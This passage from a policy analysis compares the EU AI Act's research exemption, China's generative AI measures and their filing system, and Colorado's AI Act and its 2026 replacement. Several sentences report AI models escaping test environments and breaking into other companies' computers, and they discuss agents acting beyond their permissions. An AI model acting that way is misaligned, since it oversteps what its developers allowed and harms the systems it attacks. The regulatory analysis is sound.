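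One way to reconcile these statements is that a company has duties during testing, but the AI Office will enforce them only after something goes wrong outside the test environment. If so, regulators could punish a company for poor containment after a break-in but could not make it improve its containment beforehand. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption is as broad as some lawyers think. In response to the narrow reading, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that leave a controlled environment.

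Even under the broad reading, the AI Office's powers suit released products better than experiments, since a company cannot withdraw or recall a model it never sold. Scannell thinks fines are the most the Office can realistically threaten. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also say it has shut down the model and switched to another. He would instead check whether companies keep their promises in the code of practice, and he suggested that regulators could require limits on a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

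Other laws apply either way. A non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The EU's new product liability rules are less certain to help, since a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control without its consent. Gori asks whether that defence should be enough for an AI company, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent the escape.

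### Has the EU used its ways of updating the chapter?

The negotiators expected the chapter to age and gave the Commission several ways to update it without a new law. The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, which takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. It appears not to have done so by early December 2026, three years after negotiators agreed on the threshold.

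The Commission has had time to update the threshold. In July 2025 it planned to brief national governments that September on an update, and it preferred to keep the matter separate from the wider simplification of EU digital law. In February 2026 an internal note put a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Caution has some justification, because companies planning expensive training runs want to know which duties will apply. But the threshold had a correction mechanism from the start, so the Commission deserves more of the blame for its present state than the drafters do.

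The Act lets the Commission designate models below the threshold, so it can cover a model like DeepSeek's R1. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the Scientific Panel, but it is unclear whether it has. The panel had met only once by August 2026, so it had little chance to issue a warning. The February note gave further legislation on the criteria for systemic risk a low priority, but did not make clear whether that meant a delay beyond 2026.

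Revising the code of practice would be the easiest way to deal with agents and escapes, since the AI Office could ask for stricter containment in tests without amending the Act. For example, it could specify when a model under test may have internet access. There is no sign of a new version, and the legal study that the Commission published in October 2026 still interprets the code of July 2025. The AI Office can make some progress by enforcing the present code, which already covers loss of control and requires signatories to reassess their risks after a serious incident. A revised code would still leave the central question open, because it cannot extend the Act's duties to models that the Act exempts.

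The Commission has relied most on interpretation. Its guidelines explained which models count as general-purpose, and its statements since the summer have stretched "market placement" to cover some in-house use. Interpretation is quick and needs nobody's approval, but the Court of Justice can reject it, and a company facing a fine would have good reason to challenge it there.

After Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. The members of the Scientific Panel sounded less confident in October, warning that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate safety practices and that many incidents might go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report.

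Parliament approved the Digital Omnibus in June, a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so legislators have not yet voted on whether the research exemption should protect a company whose model escapes.

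## How have China's generative AI measures held up?

The European Commission has kept its model rules current mainly by interpreting them, and Chinese regulators have relied on interpretation even more. The text of the Interim Measures, which took 90 days from draft to signature, has not changed since July 2023. The measures took effect on schedule that August, and officials have since applied them to more than a thousand services, including kinds that did not exist when the drafters finished. Other rules now supplement them. The measures appear to have held up well, but largely because the drafters dropped the strictest provisions before adoption and left officials a lot of discretion over the rest.

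### From the April draft to the July text

Read literally, the April 2023 draft would have kept nearly every chatbot off the market. In the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*, Article 4 required generated content to be "true and accurate". Language models produce likely text, some of which is false, and no developer knew how to prevent that. The Cyberspace Administration of China's final text requires providers only to take "effective measures", suited to the type of service, to make their output more accurate and reliable.

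| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of output | Must be true and accurate | Provider takes effective measures to improve it |
| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider takes effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Copyright in training data | Data may not contain infringing content | Provider may not infringe rights that others lawfully hold |
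| Banned output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model, report to the authorities |
| Penalties where other laws are silent | Warning, suspension or termination, and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning or suspension, no fine |
| Security assessment and filing | All services for the public | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people |
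| Systems not offered to the public | Unclear | Excluded |

The changes to the training data rules matter most to developers. Companies train large models on text from billions of web pages, so no company could truthfully have promised that none of it infringes copyright. The final wording leaves room to argue about whether training on a protected work infringes the owner's rights. Providers must still use lawful sources, and they need consent or another legal ground to train on personal information.

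The three-month deadline was the draft's most concrete duty and probably its least workable. Further training makes a bad answer less likely but can't guarantee that no user will get it again by asking a different question. The final text drops the deadline but adds a requirement that providers report any illegal content they find to the authorities.

Dropping the fine barely weakened the regulators. At 2023 exchange rates, 100,000 yuan was about $14,000, which is trivial for a company like Baidu or Alibaba. An order to suspend a service is a far more serious threat. For most violations, both versions refer officials to the penalties in other statutes, such as the Cybersecurity Law.

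The exclusion of services not offered to the public may have been less of a concession than it looks. The English translation reads as if the draft covered research and development in its own right, but the Chinese sentence can also mean that it covered only those who develop or use generative AI to serve the public. The final text makes clear that companies, universities and other bodies may develop and use the technology without following the measures, as long as they do not offer it to people in mainland China. This exclusion is broader than the EU's research exemption because it also covers a company's internal use.

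The regulators' main concern did not change. The academics Zou and Zhang describe the measures' aim as reducing the risks of generative AI for the public, particularly risks to the safety of information content. Both versions hold a provider responsible for what its model writes as though it had written the text itself. Both also ban output that incites subversion, separatism or the overthrow of the socialist system, and require output to respect the "Core Socialist Values".

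### Who pressed for the changes?

The agency took comments on the draft until 10 May 2023 but published neither the comments nor its reasons for the changes. Sun and Zeng, in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, an analysis of the draft for the Future of Privacy Forum, had to infer what the comments probably contained from public statements by companies and legal experts. Industry and lawyers did press for changes, but we can't trace a particular edit to a particular company.

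The list of signatories is a better clue to why the text changed. The Cyberspace Administration published the draft alone, but six other bodies signed the final version with it. Four of them (the planning agency and the ministries of education, science and industry) are responsible for promoting research or economic growth. The final text also gained two articles that encourage innovation in algorithms and chips and the sharing of public training data, a principle of "equal emphasis on development and security", and a reference to the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as one of its legal foundations. One would expect those four departments to want these additions, and each could have delayed the text by refusing to sign.

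This makes the drafting look less hurried than one might expect of a 90-day process. Officials with different interests evidently read the draft closely and bargained over it, and they removed the provisions most likely to fail. A European Parliament committee might have taken a year to do the same.

### How the filing system works

Article 17 has the most effect of any article in the measures. It requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase comes from a 2018 rule on online services, and officials read it broadly enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public.

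In practice, a company applies to the cyberspace office of its province before launch. It submits an assessment of its own model, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords, and the questions it used for testing. The provincial office reviews the file and passes it to the national agency. Chinese officials call this "filing", but it works like a licence because the company has to wait for the agency to accept the file. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also testing models themselves with batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

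A company that builds a product on someone else's filed model follows a simpler route and registers with its local cyberspace office. Companies on either route must display the model's name and its filing or registration number in the product.

The agency completed the first filings at the end of August 2023, about two weeks after the measures took effect, and Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the public the same day. The register has grown quickly since. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 filed services by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year, plus 435 registered applications. The latest official figures, in the Cyberspace Administration's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), show 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications by 31 October 2026. More services completed filing in the first ten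 months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

Nobody had written down what a passing model looked like when the filings began. The committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, known as TC260, published its basic security requirements for generative AI services on 29 February 2024, six months later. They list 31 risks in five groups, from subversive content and discrimination to commercial violations and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. They also set numerical tests:

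- The company must sample each source of training data, and may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.
- It needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable.
- It needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
- It needs at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, politics and culture, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

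The last test is meant to stop companies from passing the others with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. In April 2025 the government turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. The standard is officially voluntary, but a company that wants its filing accepted has little reason to ignore it.

The Chinese agency began accepting and rejecting models before it published the criteria, which kept the measures on schedule, whereas the EU's high-risk rules had to wait for their standards. But the first companies to apply in China had to guess what would pass and depended on the goodwill of the officials who decided.

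### A quick rule among other quick rules

The Interim Measures were China's third rule on algorithms in less than two years, although they are often described as a response to ChatGPT. China made all three quickly by European standards.

| Rule | First public draft | Issued | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 126 |
| Deep synthesis (AI-generated media) | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 301 |
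| Interim Measures for generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 90 |
| Labelling of AI-generated content | 14 September 2024 | 7 March 2025 | 174 |
| Human-like interactive services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 104 |

The Interim Measures took about half as long as the other four rules on average, which was quick even for China. But the human-like rules took only two weeks longer than the Interim Measures, at a time when there was no panic over a new chatbot. The EU's model chapter was hasty in that it departed from the normal procedure, and that description doesn't fit the Interim Measures well.

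Regulators did much of the preparatory work in the first two rules. The rule on recommendation algorithms covers feeds, search results, the dispatch of drivers and algorithms that generate content, according to a summary by the law firm Han Kun. Providers must file their algorithms and let users switch off personalisation, and they may not charge customers different prices on unreasonable grounds. The deep synthesis rule, which regulators issued five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, covers AI-generated text, voices, music, images and virtual people, and requires labels on such content.

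A Chinese version of ChatGPT would already have fallen under two binding rules in January 2023, one on algorithms and one on deep synthesis. Article 12 of the Interim Measures takes its labelling duty from the deep synthesis rule, and Article 17 takes its filing procedure from the algorithm rule. The Interim Measures mainly added duties about training data and a clear statement that the provider is responsible for the output. Both older rules are also still in force, and neither has needed rewriting. Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University, told Legal Daily in July 2026 that China's AI governance also relies on tools that regulators had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce.

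### Amended or only supplemented?

The Interim Measures have not changed since the seven departments signed them in 2023, and the agency's notice of 20 November 2026 still cites them as the basis for the register. But a company that read only the 2023 text would now miss a large part of its duties.

The labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, are the most direct supplement to the generative AI measures, expanding the single sentence in Article 12 into detailed instructions. Providers must attach labels that people can see or hear and embed hidden ones in a file's metadata. A mandatory technical standard sets out the format. In February 2026 regulators cracked down on false content that carried no AI label, according to a monthly bulletin by the law firm Merits & Tree.

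The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, changed the penalties under the Interim Measures without amending the measures themselves. It raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to deal with banned content to 10 million yuan. Because Article 21 of the measures refers to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties, a chatbot provider can now face a maximum fine 100 times the one that the drafters removed in 2023. The amended law also includes a new article on AI, which supports research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger monitoring of risks.

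The rules on human-like services deal with a product that the 2023 text barely anticipated, chatbots that act as friends or partners. The 2023 measures say only that providers must prevent minors from relying too much on generative AI. Digital Policy Alert lists the new rules as adopted on 10 April 2026 and in force from 15 July. Regulators narrowed the draft of these rules as well. The December 2025 draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, images, sound or video. According to Jiang's China Daily report, *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (2026), the final rules cover those that offer "sustained" emotional interaction, so an ordinary assistant with a friendly tone is more likely to escape them.

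Chinese regulators are still adding AI rules. In March 2026 they issued rules on ethical review, which require organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks to set up ethics committees, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In April the Cyberspace Administration published draft rules on digital virtual humans, in keeping with regulators' tendency to write a separate rule for each new product.

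A larger change would come from revising the Internet Information Services Measures, an administrative regulation from 2000 that outranks the Interim Measures. The agency first asked for comments on a revision in January 2021 and published a second draft in July 2026. According to Yicai, a business news outlet, the second draft has a new section on "intelligent information services" that would require labels on AI-generated content and forbid providers to force AI services on users or use algorithms to disrupt online opinion. China issued all five quick rules in the table while it was still preparing this revision.

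Slaughter and May's *Full steam ahead*, a law firm's note from July 2023, drew attention to the word "interim" in the measures' title, but in Chinese practice the word is little indication that rules will be replaced soon. The government adopted "interim" value-added tax regulations in 1993 and replaced them with a statute only in 2026.

### The AI law that keeps receding

China also tried the slower route. In June 2023, a month before the Interim Measures, the State Council put a draft AI law on its list of bills to send to the legislature. The bill was on the list again in 2024. The State Council's 2025 plan left it out and instead included work on legislation for the "healthy development" of AI, and many observers concluded that the government had dropped the idea.

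That conclusion is now partly out of date. The State Council's plan for 2026 calls for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, but the legislature's own plan for that year does not include AI among its 15 bills for continued review or its 19 for a first reading. AI appears instead at the end of a list of preparatory projects, which the relevant bodies should study and draft and the legislature may review if circumstances allow. On 3 November 2026 an official of the planning agency again promised to speed up a basic, comprehensive law, but Caixin, a Chinese financial magazine, noted that there was still no national statute on AI.

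Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences defended this order of events to Legal Daily. He argued that legislators should start with rules that are, in a common Chinese phrase, small, fast and agile, and write a general law only once they understand the technology and its uses well enough, because a law that tries to cover everything ends up as empty principles. Yet he also wants the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to move from departmental rules into a higher law within three to five years, to give them more authority. The filing system currently has a thin legal basis. Article 17 mentions a security assessment and an algorithm filing but not the separate register of generative AI services, even though registration determines whether a company may launch its main product.

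China's quick generative AI rules may be part of the reason it still has no general AI law, so the law's absence is weak evidence that writing rules quickly works better. Once regulators could supervise chatbots without a statute, ministries had less reason to settle the harder questions that a general law would raise, such as who owns training data and how to divide liability among developers, providers and users.

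### Agents and models that anyone can download

Officials have extended the filing system to new products with little difficulty. In July 2026 seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence, completed filing under the Interim Measures, according to the agency's announcement, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). Three more followed in September, including "YOYO Claw", according to Yicai's *网信中国：3款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案* (2026). The list for September and October also includes a human-like service. The measures needed no new wording to cover these products, because their definition includes any model that can generate text, images, audio, video or similar content.

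AI agents are harder to fit into the measures. The definition covers them because their models generate text, but the tests in the national standard mostly check a model's output and training data. An agent could book the wrong flight or empty a bank account without writing a forbidden sentence. In November 2026 Xinhua, the state news agency, described a phone with the Doubao assistant, made by TikTok's parent company ByteDance. When the owner asks for a car home at six, the assistant opens a ride-hailing service and chooses the car and route on its own. The article quoted a researcher at a government-linked institute on the risks of such products, which include leaks of private data, actions beyond an agent's permissions and loss of control. One survey that Xinhua cited found that 40.3% of Chinese companies used agents in the first half of 2026, up from 17.3% at the end of 2024.

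The government has responded with further documents. Three departments issued joint guidance on agents that lists 19 typical uses, and standards bodies have published seven national standards for connecting agents to one another. On 6 November 2026 the industry ministry published a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed, according to a separate Xinhua report. The notice calls for controls on what an agent may access and do, and for risk assessments as part of the approval that telecoms equipment already needs to connect to the network. Experts must review plans for upgrading devices already in use. The ministry also wants app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. This addresses an existing conflict, as some users were locked out of WeChat after ByteDance previewed its phone assistant in December 2025.

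Most of this is guidance, meant as much to promote agents as to restrain them. The State Council wants agents and similar applications to reach more than 90% of their potential users by 2030. In the autumn of 2026, Beijing's city government adopted ten measures to speed up the industry, including one to "explore" a system of supervision by type and level of risk, Science and Technology Daily reported. China has started to write rules for agents earlier than the EU, which has yet to revise its code of practice. But three and a half years after the April draft, China still has no general binding rule on what an agent may do.

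Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, fit the Interim Measures even less well, and the measures never mention them. The best of these models are now Chinese, and Science and Technology Daily named Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as leaders of the worldwide rankings. A company that puts such a model into a public chatbot in China must file or register it like any other. But the duties in Article 14 only work if a provider can see what its users do and can stop the model from generating. The developer can do neither once someone has downloaded the model to their own computer. It is also debatable whether a developer that publishes only the weights and offers no service is a "provider". The final text includes services offered through programming interfaces "and other means", which an official could read as including or excluding published weights.

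The measures protect only the public in mainland China and do not cover unreleased models. If a Chinese developer's unreleased model broke into another company's computers, as American models did in July 2026, Article 2 would exclude the developer from the Interim Measures. The Cybersecurity Law's ban on hacking would still apply, but China has no rule comparable to the EU's chapter that requires makers of the most capable models to assess such risks as a condition of selling them.

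### How much enforcement?

Regulators enforce the measures in two ways. The first is to screen services before launch. The register lists only those that passed, and the agency does not publish a list of refusals or explain them, so nobody outside knows how many companies gave up, or why.

The other is the campaign, a period of a few months in which offices across the country look for a particular kind of violation. The first stage of the 2026 campaign against the misuse of AI dealt with more than 14,000 offending AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. The first stage of a similar 2025 campaign dealt with about 3,500 products. In Beijing alone, the 2026 campaign removed 57 apps and acted against 2,337 accounts by October. These totals mix violations of several rules, and officials chose what to count, so the totals are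 evidence of activity more than of results. Still, no other rule in this comparison has been in regular use for as long.

Courts have used the measures too. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court held that the company had failed to take reasonable care, partly because it lacked a complaints channel, warnings to users about infringement and labels on its images, all of which the measures address. It awarded 10,000 yuan in damages but did not order the company to delete training data, because the company had bought access to another firm's model.

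### Vague text or no opposition?

The simplest explanation for why the measures have lasted is that they contain little that could go out of date. They use general phrases such as "effective measures" and "promptly", and the final text omits the draft provisions that would have dated, above all the three-month deadline. Specific requirements, such as the 5% limit on harmful data, are in standards that a committee can rewrite, and the officials who review each filing can demand more of a new kind of product without waiting for anyone else. By contrast, the EU's negotiators put the number 10^25 into the Act itself, and it has become dated.

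A more sceptical explanation is that nobody has the power to overturn the measures. Chinese courts do not accept lawsuits against a departmental rule itself. A judge can decline to apply a rule that conflicts with a higher law in a given case, but cannot strike it down. There is no opposition party to campaign for repeal, and companies whose products need the agency's approval have good reason to keep their objections private. Survival is therefore much weaker evidence of a rule's quality than it would be in Colorado or Brussels.

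Another rule from the same agency helps separate the two explanations. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration required companies to pass a security assessment before sending personal data abroad, and set precise thresholds, one of them at 100,000 people. Businesses, especially foreign ones, complained that ordinary transfers were being delayed. In March 2024 the agency raised the main threshold to a million people and exempted common cases such as hotel bookings and cross-border shopping. It faced no court order or election, but still changed the rule after 18 months because it was hurting trade.

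Chinese rules can change even without pressure from courts, because the agency revises a specific rule when it causes enough trouble. The Interim Measures have not been revised partly because problems can be settled one filing at a time. A company that finds a requirement unreasonable negotiates with its provincial office, so the text doesn't need to change.

But there is little evidence of the filing system's harms because it has no independent review. If it delays useful products, favours companies with good connections or leads models to avoid whole areas of public life, a foreign rival or a newspaper might suspect it, but no court will order the agency to hand over its files. The public can see the 1,245 accepted services but not the rejected ones.

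## Why did Colorado replace its AI Act before it took effect?

Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law before any company had to follow it. They had faced a court challenge and an open lobbying fight, neither of which Chinese regulators have had to face over the Interim Measures. Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act, went through the legislature in four weeks in the spring of 2024, and that haste did some damage. But a few more months in 2024 would probably not have saved the main duties that legislators gave up in 2026, because companies and consumer groups had failed to agree on them in two years of talks.

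### Four weeks in the legislature

Colorado legislators had little time to debate the AI Act, according to the dates in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Senator Robert Rodriguez introduced the bill on 10 April 2024, near the end of the 120-day session. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on 24 April by 3 votes to 2, after replacing everything below the opening line with the text in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024). The full Senate postponed its debate three times and passed the bill on Friday 3 May. The House held its committee hearing the next day, adopted six amendments in five days and passed the bill by 41 votes to 22 on 8 May, the last day of the session. The Senate accepted the House's version the same day.

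Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on 17 May, 37 days after its introduction. The Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis wrote to legislators that he was signing "with reservations" and hoped that industry leaders and others would "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect. He worried that the law could stifle innovation, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. He also objected that the bill regulated the results of using AI regardless of a company's intent, and asked legislators to reconsider this.

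### What the 2024 act required

The act covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, an important decision about a person's job, schooling, home, loan, insurance or healthcare. These uses were close to those on the EU's high-risk list, but the act was mainly about discrimination. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system "results in an unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their age, disability, ethnicity or another protected trait. Because the definition included "impact", a company could break the law without intending to discriminate.

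Companies had to use reasonable care to protect people from this kind of discrimination. If a firm sold software for ranking job applicants and a hospital used it, the act classed the firm as a developer and the hospital as a deployer, and gave them different duties.

The developer had to give the hospital documentation, including whatever the hospital needed to assess the software's impact. The developer also had to publish a statement about its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the software had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and its customers.

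The hospital had to run a risk-management programme, complete an impact assessment and check the software every year for discrimination. It had to tell applicants that the software would play a substantial part in the decision. A rejected applicant could correct wrong data and appeal, with a person reviewing the decision if that was technically feasible.

If a company took these steps, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. The act also gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk-management framework and found and corrected their own violations. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so a rejected applicant could not sue under it.

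### Two years of attempted repairs

The act set a start date of 1 February 2026, more than 20 months after it was signed. In the same session, legislators created a task force of politicians, officials, company representatives and consumer advocates to recommend improvements. Industry came to the talks with detailed requests, such as *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a copy of the act marked up by the software trade association BSA.

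The task force reported in February 2025 and sorted the disputed points by how close members were to agreement. They largely agreed on some clarifications but firmly disagreed about the duty of care itself, the exemption for small businesses, and whether a company should get a chance to fix a violation before the state sued.

On 28 April 2025, nine days before the session ended, Rodriguez introduced a bill to amend the act. It would have narrowed some definitions and exempted more small companies, but it satisfied neither side, and he had a committee kill it a week later. Polis and Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to enforce the act, both asked to delay the act until January 2027. Representative Brianna Titone, one of the act's House sponsors, helped block a last-minute attempt to delay it.

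In August 2025 Polis called a special session, mainly to close a gap in the state budget, and put the AI act on its agenda. The act's sponsors proposed a much shorter law that focused on disclosure and would have made developers and deployers jointly liable for discrimination. Negotiations broke down over that liability, and the legislature only postponed the act's start date to 30 June 2026.

The next attempt came from a working group convened by the governor, which published a framework on 17 March 2026. The framework would remove many of the act's most burdensome requirements and concentrate on transparency and notice, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*. It also addressed overlaps with existing law. For example, a lender could send a rejected borrower one notice that satisfied both federal credit law and the state's AI rules,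 according to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*.

Rodriguez and his colleagues then introduced Senate Bill 26-189, which resembles the framework, on 1 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) lists votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, 13 days after its introduction. The original act took almost three times as long, so the replacement was the hastier law if haste is measured only by the time between introduction and signature.

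### The xAI lawsuit

On 9 April 2026 xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, sued Weiser in federal court to block the 2024 act. The working group had published its framework three weeks earlier, so the lawsuit cannot have started the push for a replacement, although it may have sped it up.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company made six claims, including that the act violated its freedom of speech by forcing developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. xAI pointed out that the act's definition of discrimination left out measures meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and argued that this exclusion wrote discrimination into law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI also called key provisions unconstitutionally vague and objected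 to the act's burden on interstate trade.

The US Justice Department joined the case on 24 April on xAI's side. It argued that any company that uses AI will find differences in outcomes between groups, and that the act would push the company to adjust its system by race or sex to remove them. Checking software for unequal results requires comparing groups, and American employment law has expected employers to make such comparisons for decades. The objection therefore goes well beyond AI and would have applied to a more carefully drafted act as well.

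No judge has ruled on any of these claims. Weiser agreed to a pause, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set its terms in a *Minute Order* (2026) on 27 April. The attorney general may not investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order covers the 2024 act and any replacement passed in the same session. xAI does not have to file its request until 28 days after the state adopts final rules under the new law, and it had not filed it by mid-November.

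The new duties apply from 1 January 2027, but the attorney general won't be able to punish violations committed in the first weeks, and perhaps the first months. If Weiser adopts the rules on 31 December, xAI will have until 28 January to file, and the judge will need time after that. xAI may have to rewrite its complaint first, because the new law drops the duty that the complaint mainly attacked.

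On 8 June, Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) told readers that they were 22 days from the country's first real AI enforcement deadline, although Polis had already signed the replacement and the court had barred enforcement of both laws. The repeal, like most of the replacement, takes effect only on 1 January 2027, so one could argue that the old duties formally existed for the second half of 2026. But nobody could enforce them, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the old act "never implemented".

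### Old and new duties

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, replaces the term "high-risk artificial intelligence system" with "automated decision-making technology". The new term covers any technology that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that helps someone make a decision about a person.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 act | Result |
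|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Risk-management programme, impact assessment, yearly review | Deployers | None | Dropped |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None | Dropped |
| Public statement about systems and their risks | Developers and deployers | None | Dropped |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Included material for impact assessments | Intended uses, kinds of training data, known limits, instructions | Kept, shorter |
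| Notice that a system will influence a decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough | Kept |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | Main reasons for the decision | The decision and the system's role in it, within 30 days | Kept, changed |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Review by a person | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable | Kept, changed |
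| Time to fix a violation | No general right | 60 days, until 2030, if a fix is possible | Added |
| Sharing of liability | No explicit rule | By each company's share of the fault | Added |

The main change is that companies no longer have to look for discrimination before it happens. An applicant rejected because of a biased ranking can get an explanation, correct the data and ask for human review, but the new law doesn't require the employer to test the ranking first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects to this change in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, calling the lost provisions important safety and testing requirements. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the change as an improvement that moves attention from the technology to its results. I think EPIC is closer to the truth,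 since the 2024 act was already about results and the new one removes the duty to prevent bad ones.

Colorado's older anti-discrimination laws still apply, and people can still sue under them. In such a case, the court must now divide the fault between developer and deployer, and neither can use a contract to make the other pay for its share. The 2024 act had no such liability rules (Holland & Knight, 2026). In August 2025, the sponsors had proposed making developers and deployers liable together. They got less than that, but developers can still be held liable.

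The new law may cover more software than the old one. The 2024 act covered an AI system only if it was a "substantial factor" in a decision. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that the system's output now only has to be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome, which is probably a lower bar. Legislators also removed a conditional exemption for banks and some other federally regulated companies, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). But they exempted most uses in healthcare other than hiring, as well as FDA-regulated medical devices.

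No advance in AI forced Colorado to rewrite the law. Both versions pass the test of fit reasonably well because they define their scope by the decision rather than by the kind of AI. An AI agent that screens tenants for a landlord in 2027 falls under the new law as easily as a simple scoring program would have in 2024. The legislature did regulate companion-style and general chatbots, but in a separate 2026 act with duties such as telling users that they are talking to an AI and responding to signs of self-harm.

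### The rules are late again

The new law requires the attorney general to adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office published a first draft on 11 August and planned to circulate a revised one by 23 September, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The revised draft came out on 6 October, and the public hearing took place on 26 October.

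Seyfarth's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules for Its AI and Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026) argued that the August draft created more work for companies than the two laws suggested. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that business groups at the hearing asked Weiser for more time and warned of conflicts with other laws. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked him to strengthen the rules.

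Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The Chamber wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Weiser's office offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw objects that this promise does not bind the office later. He also complains that the office has published no estimate of compliance costs. Those are reasonable points. Companies will have a few weeks at most between the final rules and the start date, much as providers of general-purpose models did after the EU's code of practice appeared.

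Enforcement will probably be light. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time.

### Was haste to blame?

The best evidence for haste is that the state agreed to rewrite the law almost as soon as it passed. The Senate committee replaced the whole text two weeks after introduction, House members had five days to understand it, and the governor asked for changes in the letter announcing that he had signed it. The legislature, the governor and the attorney general might have been less eager to revise the law if they had settled their differences before it passed.

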